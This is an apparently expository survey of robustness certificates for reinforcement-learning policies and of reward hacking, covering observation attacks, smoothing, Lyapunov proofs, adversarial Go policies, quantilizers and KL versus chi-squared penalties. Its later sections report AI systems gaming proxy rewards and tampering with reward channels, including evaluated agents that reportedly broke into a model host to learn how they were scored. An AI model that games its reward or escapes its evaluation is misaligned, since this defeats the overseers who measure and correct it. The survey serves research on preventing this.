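The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count less, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. The value of a state is the expected discounted total reward from that state onward. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to increase this total.

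*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) models an attacker who changes only what the policy observes. When the true state is $s$, the attacker shows the policy a state $\hat{s}$ from a perturbation set $B(s)$. The policy chooses its action based on $\hat{s}$, but the action takes effect in $s$.

Their example has three states and two actions, and the attacker may show any state as any other. The best ordinary policy gets a reward of 1 at every step, for a value of 100. The attacker can make it choose the wrong action every time, which lowers the value to 0. A policy that picks actions by coin flip has a value of 50 with or without the attacker, because its choices don't depend on the observed state. No policy is best from every starting state here, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many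 states and actions always has such a policy.

Against a fixed policy $\pi$, the attacker's own task is an ordinary decision process, in which showing a state is the action. The worst-case value therefore satisfies

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

With a few thousand states, a computer can solve this exactly by repeated substitution. With camera images as states, it can't.

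### How much reward a small shift can cost

For larger problems, Zhang and colleagues bound the loss through the policy's action probabilities. Let $D$ be the largest amount by which an allowed change of observation can shift the probability of any set of actions, in any state. If no single reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size, their theorem limits the loss of value to

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D.$$

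This constant is slightly too small. The proof relies on an earlier theorem, and one term has lost a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ on the way. With the factor restored, the limit becomes

$$\frac{2\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, D.$$

A small example with $\gamma = 0.5$ confirms the error. A machine yields a reward of 1 per step while it runs, and −1 per step from the moment it breaks. The policy never breaks the machine when given the true state, but breaks it with probability 0.1 per step when given the altered one. The attack lowers the value by 0.73, which exceeds the published bound of 0.6 but not the corrected bound of 0.8.

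For $\gamma = 0.99$, the correction raises the constant only from 19,802 to 20,000 times $R_{\max}$. With either constant, the bound is informative only if $D$ is below about 1%, or $1-\gamma$ in general, because no policy can lose more than $200\,R_{\max}$, the gap between earning the highest and the lowest reward forever. If rewards are never negative, the most a policy can lose is $100\,R_{\max}$ and the threshold falls to 0.5%, but subtracting half of $R_{\max}$ from every reward brings it back to 1%.

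The bound is this weak because some environments are this fragile. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a 1% chance of breaking the machine at each step lowers the policy's value from 100 to about −0.5. The true loss may be far smaller in an environment where mistakes are easy to undo, but a bound that depends only on the policy cannot reflect that.

Many policies always take the highest-scoring action. For them, $D$ is 0 if no allowed change can alter any action and 1 otherwise, so the theorem is useful only if every action is provably stable. Zhang and colleagues trained game-playing networks with a penalty based on linear relaxations, then counted the actions that the relaxations could certify during 50 games. Each pixel could change by up to 1/255.

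| Game | Reward without attack | Reward under attack | Certified actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,235 | 1,235 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 44,638 | 44,678 | 47.5% |

Under attack, an ordinary network's Pong score drops from 21 to −21, the lowest possible. The attacker cannot change any of the robust Pong network's actions in the recorded games, so those games would unfold identically and the total reward is certain. In BankHeist, 1.6% of actions have no certificate. Changing one action can lead to states that no recorded game visited, so the certificates for the other 98.4% do not guarantee anything about the final score.

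### Certificates on the total reward

Zhang and colleagues considered a certified total reward impossible for most tasks. A year later, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, obtained one with random noise. Their method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation and lets individual actions change. The attacker has a Euclidean budget $B$ for the whole episode:

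$$\sqrt{\|\varepsilon_1\|^2 + \|\varepsilon_2\|^2 + \cdots} \;\leq\; B,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the change to observation $t$. If the noisy policy reaches a chosen total reward with probability $p$ when there is no attack, then under any such attack it does so with probability at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right).$$

With $p = 0.9$, this is 0.78 for $B = 0.5\sigma$, 0.61 for $B = \sigma$ and 0.24 for $B = 2\sigma$.

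The formula is the same as for smoothed classifiers, but it needed a new proof because an attacker can adapt during the game. In Pong, for example, an attacker can save the budget for the moment when the ball nears the paddle. These choices depend on the earlier noise, so the attacked observations no longer follow the shifted Gaussian distribution that the classifier proof requires. Kumar and colleagues proved that an adaptive attacker cannot push the probability below the bound for an attacker who uses the whole budget on one number in the first observation. They also constructed a game in which an attacker reaches the bound exactly, so a better certificate would have to use information about the particular game.

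The estimate of $p$ came from 10,000 noisy episodes. For games with many possible scores, the bound on the average score came from adding up bounds on the probability of exceeding each score. With this many episodes and 95% confidence, the allowance for sampling error is about 1.4 percentage points at each score.

The experiments on smoothed policies covered two control tasks, Cartpole and Mountain Car, and two video games, Freeway and a one-point version of Pong that lasts about 100 steps. In Pong and Cartpole, the certified average reward of the smoothed policy was higher than the reward an undefended policy got under attack. An attack on the smoothed policies did much less damage than the certificates allow, either because the certificates are loose for these games or because the attack was weak.

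The certificates did not extend to a full game of Pong. An attacker who changes each of $T$ observations by the same Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ uses a total budget of $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$, so a fixed budget covers smaller changes per observation as the game gets longer. The budget needed also grows with the number of pixels. Changing all 7,056 pixels of a frame by 1/255, as in the table above, uses a budget of about 0.33, or 3.3 over 100 frames. Covering that budget would take noise several times larger than the full range from black to white.

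CROP, Wu and colleagues' 2022 framework, certifies both single actions and total reward. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes its two methods for certifying total reward. "Global smoothing" samples noisy runs, much as Kumar and colleagues do. "Local smoothing" works out which actions an attack could cause in each state, then searches the resulting runs for the lowest reward. Local smoothing gives tighter, deterministic bounds, but the search can grow exponentially. With two possible actions at each of 20 steps, there may be about a million runs to check.

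Later work changes how the bound is computed or what it covers. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the average reward directly by optimisation instead of deriving it from the probability of each score. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies to have a larger certified radius. The 2026 paper on risk-sensitive learning certifies an exponential utility, which gives bad outcomes extra weight. For example, a policy that earns 100 in 90% of runs and nothing in the rest has an average reward of 90, but its exponential utility is only 23 under the common form $-10\log \mathbb{E}[e^{-R/10}]$, where $R$ is the total reward. Exponential utility is often the better quantity to certify for a safety-critical system, because a policy with a high average reward can still fail disastrously in rare cases.

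### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Much stronger guarantees are possible when engineers know the equations that govern the system. Write $x' = f(x, \pi(x))$ for the state one step after $x$ under the policy $\pi$. A Lyapunov function $V$ is zero at the target state, positive elsewhere, and satisfies

$$V(x') < V(x)$$

for every $x$ other than the target in a region $\{x : V(x) \leq c\}$. A run that starts in the region can never leave it, and under mild conditions such as continuity it converges to the target.

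A barrier function $h$ proves safety without requiring convergence. It is negative at every unsafe state, and whenever $h(x) \geq 0$ at a state $x$, the next state $x'$ also has $h(x') \geq 0$. A run that starts with $h \geq 0$ therefore never reaches an unsafe state. This guarantee covers runs of any length, although both conditions concern only a single step.

The system from the start of this section shows why errors need not pile up. Let $x' = 1.2x + u$, with the controller $u = -0.5x$, which two ReLU units can compute. Then $x' = 0.7x$, and $V(x) = |x|$ is a Lyapunov function. Now let an attacker change each observation by up to 0.1. The controller's action is off by at most 0.05, so

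$$|x'| \leq 0.7|x| + 0.05.$$

From anywhere in $[-1, 1]$, the next state is within 0.75 of the target, and the distance keeps shrinking while it is above 1/6. Even an attacker who interferes at every step can't push the system out of $[-1, 1]$. The general bound on lost reward can't provide this guarantee, because it doesn't account for the controller's ability to correct earlier errors.

To check the condition, engineers combine the policy, the equations and $V$ into one network that computes $V(x) - V(x')$. A verifier then proves that the output is positive over the region, just as it proves that a classifier's margin is positive. The difference is zero at the target and too small nearby for loose bounds to prove it positive, so specifications often exclude a small area around the target.

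Ladner and colleagues describe two VNN-COMP benchmarks of this kind. The cersyve benchmark covers control tasks with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Each problem is to determine, over the entire bounded state space, whether a learned barrier function excludes all unsafe states and whether every run that starts in the safe set stays there. In LSNC-ReLU, the task is to verify a Lyapunov condition for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, with six state variables and a network of only 275 parameters. Its specifications cover rings $c_1 < V(x) < c_2$, which avoid the difficulty at the target.

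In LSNC-ReLU, a small ReLU network replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion, so a proof applies to a real quadrotor only if the difference between this network and the real motion is also bounded. Finding $V$ can also be hard. Researchers usually train it together with the controller, and when a proof fails, a different $V$ may still prove the controller stable.

The number of state variables limits these proofs more than network size does, because the condition must hold over a whole region and each added variable greatly increases the number of boxes that input splitting needs. For example, Clip-and-Verify took 22 hours to complete the quadrotor proof.

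### Neural controllers in the 2026 competition

A verifier can check safety over a limited time without a Lyapunov or barrier function. It starts with a set of initial states, bounds the controller's outputs over that set, and computes a set that contains every possible next state. It then repeats the process from the new set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that period.

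Errors can accumulate in this calculation even when the controller is stable. In the example, treating $x$ in $[-1, 1]$ and $u$ in $[-0.5, 0.5]$ as independent gives a next state in $[-1.7, 1.7]$ instead of $[-0.7, 0.7]$. After ten steps, the computed range reaches about ±200, while the true range has shrunk to ±0.03. Verifiers therefore use polynomials or similar tools to track how $u$ depends on $x$.

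*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four verifiers on 12 benchmarks with neural controllers. The table shows how long three of the verifiers took to complete a proof on selected problems.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 5 seconds | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
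| Robot navigation, robust training | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | no proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor, 5 seconds | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking, 40 seconds | no proof | no result | no proof |

The quadrotor has 12 state variables, so short-term proofs reach somewhat larger systems than the Lyapunov and barrier benchmarks. Training for robustness cut CORA's time on the navigation task from 412 seconds to 2. All three verifiers showed that the airplane controller can violate its specification, and they found starting conditions from which an aircraft collision-avoidance system lets two aircraft get too close.

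The docking problem has a simple system and controller, but Sasaki and colleagues attribute the verification failures to its nonlinear safety limit, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance. Simulations suggest that the controller is safe, and JuliaReach could prove it after halving the range of initial speeds. CORA could verify the cart-pole benchmark only after shrinking each of the four initial ranges to 40% of its original width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original set by volume.

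Proofs also depend on details of the model. The fourth verifier, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals. The single-pendulum controller fails under that assumption, although the other three verifiers prove it correct with fixed intervals.

None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and Sasaki and colleagues report that the set of solved problems hardly changed, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

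### Superhuman Go programs

Policies far too complex for these proofs can perform very well on average and still have severe weaknesses. KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes opponents trained specifically to beat it, which won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

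Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* and trained new opponents against each. The new opponents won 91% of games against a KataGo version trained on positions from the earlier attacks, 81% against a version that had gone through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and 78% against a program that used a vision transformer instead of the usual convolutional network. The defences stopped some known attacks but not newly trained ones, so resistance to known attacks was poor evidence of robustness.

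A smoothing certificate would not have ruled out these defeats of Go programs, because it covers only bounded changes to the program's observations, and the opponents make legal moves that the program observes correctly. Lyapunov and barrier proofs are possible for small controllers when the dynamics are known exactly, as Go's rules are. But each of a Go board's 361 points can be empty, black or white, which gives up to about $10^{172}$ arrangements. Nobody has found a function of these arrangements that proves a program keeps a winning position and is simple enough to check.

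## When the system's own reward maximisation is the adversary

The attackers in the earlier sections mostly work within a limit, such as an $\varepsilon$ bound on each pixel or a budget for altering observations. Training a policy on a proxy reward is also a search for flaws, but no $\varepsilon$ limits it. Training favours any behaviour that raises the proxy, including behaviour that exploits an error in it. The trained policy may therefore constantly exploit an error that random testing may almost never hit.

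*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a boat-racing program that scored highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

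The proxy reward is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. If $V$ and $X$ are independent standard normal variables across a system's ordinary outputs, the error averages zero overall, but $V$ and $X$ both average 2 among outputs with $U = 4$. On average, half of the proxy reward for these outputs is error, because selecting for a high proxy reward also selects for a high error.

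Verifying the policy against the proxy reward doesn't help, because the proxy itself is wrong and designers usually have no formula for the true reward. A guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how the two rewards are related, a limit on how far the policy can move from trusted behaviour, or both.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If $J_U(\pi)$ and $J_V(\pi)$ are the expected total proxy and true reward of policy $\pi$, this means that two policies exist with

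$$J_U(\pi') > J_U(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_V(\pi') < J_V(\pi).$$

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, and the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must choose a fixed set of rooms, this proxy is unhackable. Any plan with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more of the two counted rooms and loses at most the kitchen, so the true reward never falls. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but has a lower true reward.

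Even the better proxy is hackable if the robot can randomise which rooms it cleans. A robot that always cleans the attic and the kitchen has a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 1. If it instead cleans the attic and the bedroom with probability 0.8 each, and never the kitchen, the proxy reward rises to 1.6 while the true reward falls to 1.6.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

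The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum. For each state and action, it multiplies the reward by the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. Each reward is therefore a direction in the space of visit counts. Let $a$ and $b$ be the directions of the true and proxy rewards, scaled to length 1 and restricted to changes in the counts that policies can produce. If $a \neq b$, shifting the counts along $b - a$ changes the proxy in proportion to

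$$b \cdot (b - a) = 1 - a \cdot b > 0$$

and the true reward in proportion to

$$a \cdot (b - a) = a \cdot b - 1 < 0.$$

Skalse and colleagues showed that if a policy gives every action a nonzero probability, any small enough shift of this kind can be made by switching to another policy. The proxy is therefore hackable unless the two directions are identical.

The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets allow small shifts in every direction. If the set of policies is finite, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists, provided the policies don't all have the same visit counts. A network stored in finite precision technically belongs to a finite set, but that set is so large that an unhackable proxy may have to be almost the same as the true reward.

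This definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if the true reward falls only slightly or training would never find the pair. The definition also counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, though such behaviour is unlikely to arise by accident.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a weaker definition. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as typical human driving, and calls the proxy hackable only if the best policy for it earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition makes useful guarantees possible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for a repaired proxy earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. True reward could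 still fall before optimisation reaches that policy.

### When the observed reward may be false

Everitt and colleagues study a system that never sees the true reward. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the system observes. In their example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum.

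They measure an agent by its regret, the true reward it loses compared with the best policy for someone who knows all the true rewards. They prove a no-free-lunch theorem: if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any agent could have.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where each state's true reward is 1 minus the original. A different corruption function makes the observed rewards identical in both. The agent can't distinguish the two worlds, so it behaves the same in both, and its true rewards across the two add up to 1 per step. Suppose there are two states, with true rewards 1 and 0 in one world and 0 and 1 in the other. An agent that spends a share $p$ of its time in the first state loses $1-p$ per step in one world and $p$ in the other. It therefore loses at least ½ per step in at least one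 world, where the largest possible loss is 1.

The theorem allows the observed reward to be unrelated to the true one, which is too pessimistic for most systems. But limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't always help. Everitt and colleagues considered an agent that uses observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones and is told that at most two states are corrupt. After exploring, it settles in the state that looks best, which may be corrupt. With 100 states that might be corrupt, its regret can reach 0.99 per step.

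Better feedback solves this version of the problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no way to check a false reading. If it can also learn about the shower from other rooms, for example by asking a person in the kitchen, it can compare reports. Suppose at most $k$ states give false reports. The agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than $2k$ states (21 when $k = 10$), because most of those reports must be true.

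The guarantee suits faulty sensors, whose errors depend on where the agent is. It doesn't cover a person who makes the same mistake wherever the agent asks, because a majority vote then returns the mistake.

### Quantilizers

When better feedback isn't available, designers can limit optimisation. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which does this by choosing at random among good options instead of taking the best one. The motivating example is a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

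A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution $D$ over actions, such as the actions people take when demonstrating the task. It ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction $q$ of $D$'s probability, and samples from that part in proportion to $D$. With $q = 0.01$, it draws from the top 1%. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the property behind the guarantee:

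$$Q(a) \leq \frac{D(a)}{q},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the probability that the quantilizer picks action $a$. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, so the expected value of any harm that is never negative rises at most $1/q$-fold. At $q = 0.01$, a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster becomes at most 1 in 1,000. The designers don't need to know what the disaster is or which actions cause it.

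A smaller $q$ gives a higher proxy reward but a weaker limit on harm. Suppose the proxy is standard normal under $D$, the true reward is the proxy minus some harm, and the harm averages 0.01 under $D$. The guaranteed true reward first rises and then collapses as $q$ shrinks:

| $q$ | Average proxy | Largest average harm | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 2.5% | 2.34 | 0.40 | 1.94 |
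| 1% | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

No strategy that raises some action's probability by a factor of $1/q$ can guarantee more than this, because all the harm might come from that action. This result assumes that the proxy can overstate the true reward by any amount but not understate it. Carey shows that if the proxy can understate the true reward by any amount but overstate it only by a limited amount, either full optimisation or plain imitation gives a better guarantee. If the error is unlimited in both directions, only imitation has a guarantee.

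The guarantee can weaken quickly if the system quantilizes at every step. Each step can multiply the probability of a disaster by up to $1/q$, so $T$ steps can multiply it by up to $1/q^T$. With $q = 0.01$, two steps raise the upper bound for the 1 in 100,000 disaster to 1 in 10, and three steps leave no guarantee. Even with $q = 0.5$, no guarantee remains after 17 steps.

The increase is this severe only if early choices lead to situations where even trusted behaviour is much more dangerous. If $D$'s chance of a disastrous action is at most 1 in 10 million in every situation, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has a chance of at most 1 in 100,000 per step, and at most 1 in 1,000 over 100 steps. But a guarantee about every situation is much harder to obtain than one about the situations people usually meet.

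Designers can also quantilize whole plans, which limits the increase to $1/q$ however long the plan is, but this greatly reduces the benefit. If a plan's score is the sum of 100 independent standard normal numbers, the top 1% of plans average about 27, whereas picking from the top 1% at each step gives an average of about 267.

Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a policy trained to maximise it leaned over and fell. Quantilizers earned more true reward than full optimisation on all three tasks, but only the $q = 0.01$ quantilizer on the hopping task clearly beat plain imitation. On the pinball game, the only task where the theory gives a guarantee, they did slightly worse than imitation. Carey had to estimate $D$ from a limited number of demonstrations, and the guarantee doesn't cover errors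 in that step.

Everitt and colleagues adapted the idea to corrupt rewards. Their agent explores every state, then picks at random among those whose observed reward is above a threshold. If at most a share $c$ of the states is corrupt, the best threshold limits the long-run regret per step to

$$1 - (1 - \sqrt{c})^2.$$

For $c = 0.1\%$, the bound is about 0.06. It assumes that the agent can stay in any state and that high rewards are common. If only a few states have high rewards, the agent is less likely to avoid a corrupt one by chance.

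### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

Developers of language models usually limit optimisation in a softer way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model on people's judgements and then train the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

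The base policy $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, and $y$ is an output. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Unlike a quantilizer, a KL penalty allows a single output to become millions of times more likely, as long as it stays rare.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this defeats the penalty when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential. The proof raises the combined probability of outputs with errors above a high threshold $t$ to $c/t$. These outputs then add at least about $c$ to the average error, while the KL divergence goes to zero as $t$ grows.

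For example, suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ for every $t \geq 1$, and $c = 10$. The average error rises by about 15 at each threshold in the table. The last column gives the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far a policy has moved.

| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 |
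| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

With a normally distributed error of the same standard deviation, the same rise would require a KL divergence of at least 150. In the last row, all but 0.001% of the outputs come from almost the same distribution as before, so the true reward barely changes unless the rare outputs are extremely good or bad. The proxy reward can grow without limit while the true reward is no better than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise it.

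The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. A model with limited output length has only finitely many outputs, so its reward has a maximum and can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. It may still behave that way over the range that matters. Designers can rule out the failure by capping the reward, but the system then ignores differences above the cap. This is a serious flaw in a trading program, where the largest gains and losses matter most.

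A KL penalty works much better if the error is independent of the true reward and its tail falls faster than any exponential. The best policy then multiplies each output's base probability by a factor proportional to

$$e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\, e^{X/\beta}.$$

Because $V$ and $X$ are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of $V$, and the policy earns the same true reward as it would by maximising $V$ directly with the same $\beta$. Kwa and colleagues state their version for all light-tailed errors, including those with an exponential tail. When the tail is exponential, however, no best policy exists once $\beta$ is small enough.

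### Overoptimisation in practice

Kwa and colleagues sampled rewards from two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The rewards mostly looked close to normally distributed, although one test of the larger model on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would score highly, and the best they found scored about 1.9 above the average. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35. If rewards were normally distributed, a policy with the same divergence could raise the average by about five standard deviations. The search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible texts, so it may have missed rare high scores.

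Light tails don't mean that a reward model is safe to optimise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023), using a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and training smaller ones to imitate it. When they picked the best of many outputs according to a small model, the change in the large model's score roughly followed

$$d\,(a - b\,d),$$

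where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The score rises, peaks at $d = a/2b$, and then falls.

Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors depend on the true reward, which violates their independence assumption. In their example, the proxy is right on average at every level of true reward. The true reward $V$ is standard normal, and the proxy equals $V$ except when $V$ is between −1 and 1, where it adds noise with variance 4. Nearly all outputs that pass a very high proxy threshold then do so because of noise, so their true reward is at most 1 however high the threshold is. Their average true reward tends to 1, not to 0 as the paper states, because outputs with $V$ near 1 need the least noise to pass. Without the noise, raising the threshold would always select better outputs.

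Reward hacking also occurs with hand-written rewards. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which optimising a deliberately flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some cases, the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapsed. Good results early in training are therefore weak evidence that further training is safe.

*Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, describes reward hacking by current language models on coding tasks as well documented. It cites evidence that some methods of supervising a model's work lead to hacks that are harder to spot. Developers usually fix the hacks they notice, which may leave models with increasingly complex hacks that nobody catches. The agenda lists a theory of this process as an open problem.

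The agenda also warns that a perfectly accurate score would not remove every danger, because many programs can pass the same tests, and a misaligned system could choose one that is correct but leaves an opening for a later attack. One proposal is to make the system choose randomly among acceptable solutions, much as a quantilizer does.

### Chi-squared penalties and coverage

A chi-squared penalty makes the extreme policies in the earlier table expensive. The divergence is

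$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - 1\right)^2\right].$$

It squares the change in each output's relative probability, so making one output a million times more likely costs a lot even if the output stays rare. If the error has standard deviation $\sigma$ under the base policy, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[X] \;\leq\; \sigma \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}.$$

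This holds for heavy-tailed errors too, as long as $\sigma$ is finite. In the example, $\sigma$ is about 0.87, so a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 1 can raise the average error by at most 0.87. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has a divergence of 99, so it can raise the average error by at most about 8.6.

The effect on the true reward has a simple formula while the penalty is strong. The policy that maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\chi^2$ changes each output's relative probability in proportion to how far its proxy reward is above or below average. As long as $\beta$ is large enough that no probability would have to go below zero, the gain in true reward is

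$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[V] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(U, V)}{2\beta}.$$

The true reward therefore rises whenever the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated under the base policy, the condition *Correlated Proxies* starts from. This guarantee no longer holds when $\beta$ becomes too small, because the policy then drops the lowest-scoring outputs and the correlation among the rest may be different. In Kwa and colleagues' example of uneven noise, the overall correlation is positive, but pushing the proxy very high still leaves the true reward near 1.

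A related result shows why a reward model needs data on the behaviour that the policy will end up with. If the model's average squared error is $s^2$ on outputs from the base policy, its average absolute error on outputs from a new policy is at most

$$s\sqrt{1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}.$$

The quantity $1 + \chi^2$ measures coverage. A low value means that the base policy already produces the new policy's outputs fairly often. With $s = 0.01$, the error is at most 0.1 if this value is 100, and at most 1 if it is 10,000.

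Huang, Zhan and colleagues used this idea in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) to design a method for training language models on human preferences. They proved that the resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, with an error that shrinks as the data grow. Standard guarantees for KL-based methods need the data to cover every policy that training might reach. However, a chi-squared guarantee is weak for behaviour that the base policy almost never produces, and a system would have to produce such behaviour to do something new.

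For a system that acts over many steps, limiting the change in each action may not be enough, as with the controllers in the previous section. According to Kwa and colleagues, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed in 2024 to instead limit the change in how often the policy visits each state.

### Does certified invariance carry over to alignment?

*The Hammer and the Nuke*, an essay on AI safety, proposes a direct link between certified robustness and systems that exploit their own rewards. It considers a system that can tamper with its reward channel, such as the memory that stores its reward. The system observes the intended reward plus a tampering term $\nu$. In standard work on corrupted rewards, an outside attacker chooses $\nu$ to make the system do badly. Here the system itself chooses $\nu$ to maximise the observed reward, so the minimum over $\nu$ becomes a maximum.

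The essay concludes from this that worst-case performance does not carry over to alignment, since a system that does well under the most harmful $\nu$ may still seek out a favourable one. It argues that invariance does carry over, because if a policy takes the same actions whatever the reward channel contains, tampering can't change its behaviour and the system has no incentive to tamper. The essay therefore considers randomized smoothing, interval bound propagation and Lipschitz networks more relevant to alignment than adversarial training.

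These methods usually prove invariance only within a small distance $\varepsilon$. The essay's definition requires the policy to take the same actions whatever the reward channel contains, and tampering may change a stored value from 0.3 to its maximum. A certificate for changes of up to 8/255 does not cover such a change. A verifier could in principle take the channel's whole range as the perturbation set, but it is simpler never to give the policy the channel's contents as an input, which makes the policy exactly invariant without any certificate.

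Even exact invariance doesn't remove the incentive to tamper. Suppose a system can earn an observed reward of 1 per step by working or 10 by tampering. The policy "always tamper" ignores what the reward channel contains, so it meets the essay's definition. It also earns the most observed reward, so training on that reward would favour it. The incentive comes from the higher reward, whether or not that reward changes the system's later actions. Many systems trained by reinforcement learning never receive their reward as an input but can still learn to exploit it.

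To remove the incentive, designers have to change how the system evaluates outcomes. The essay mentions a method from later work by Everitt and colleagues, in which the system judges possible futures by its current reward function instead of the one that tampering would produce. In the example, the system would then judge a future with a tampered channel by the work done in it, and no work would be done. A certificate that small input changes don't alter the system's actions doesn't show that it evaluates futures this way, because that is a property of its objective.

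The essay also dismisses worst-case performance too quickly. Suppose the system treats an observed reward of 10 from a tampered channel as evidence only that the true reward is between 0 and 10. If it maximises the lowest true reward consistent with what it observes, it chooses to work, because working guarantees a reward of 1 and tampering guarantees only 0. Quantilizers and chi-squared penalties have similar worst-case guarantees, which hold for every harm or error within the stated limits. The value of such a guarantee depends on whether its worst case covers errors in the reward that the system's own actions can cause.

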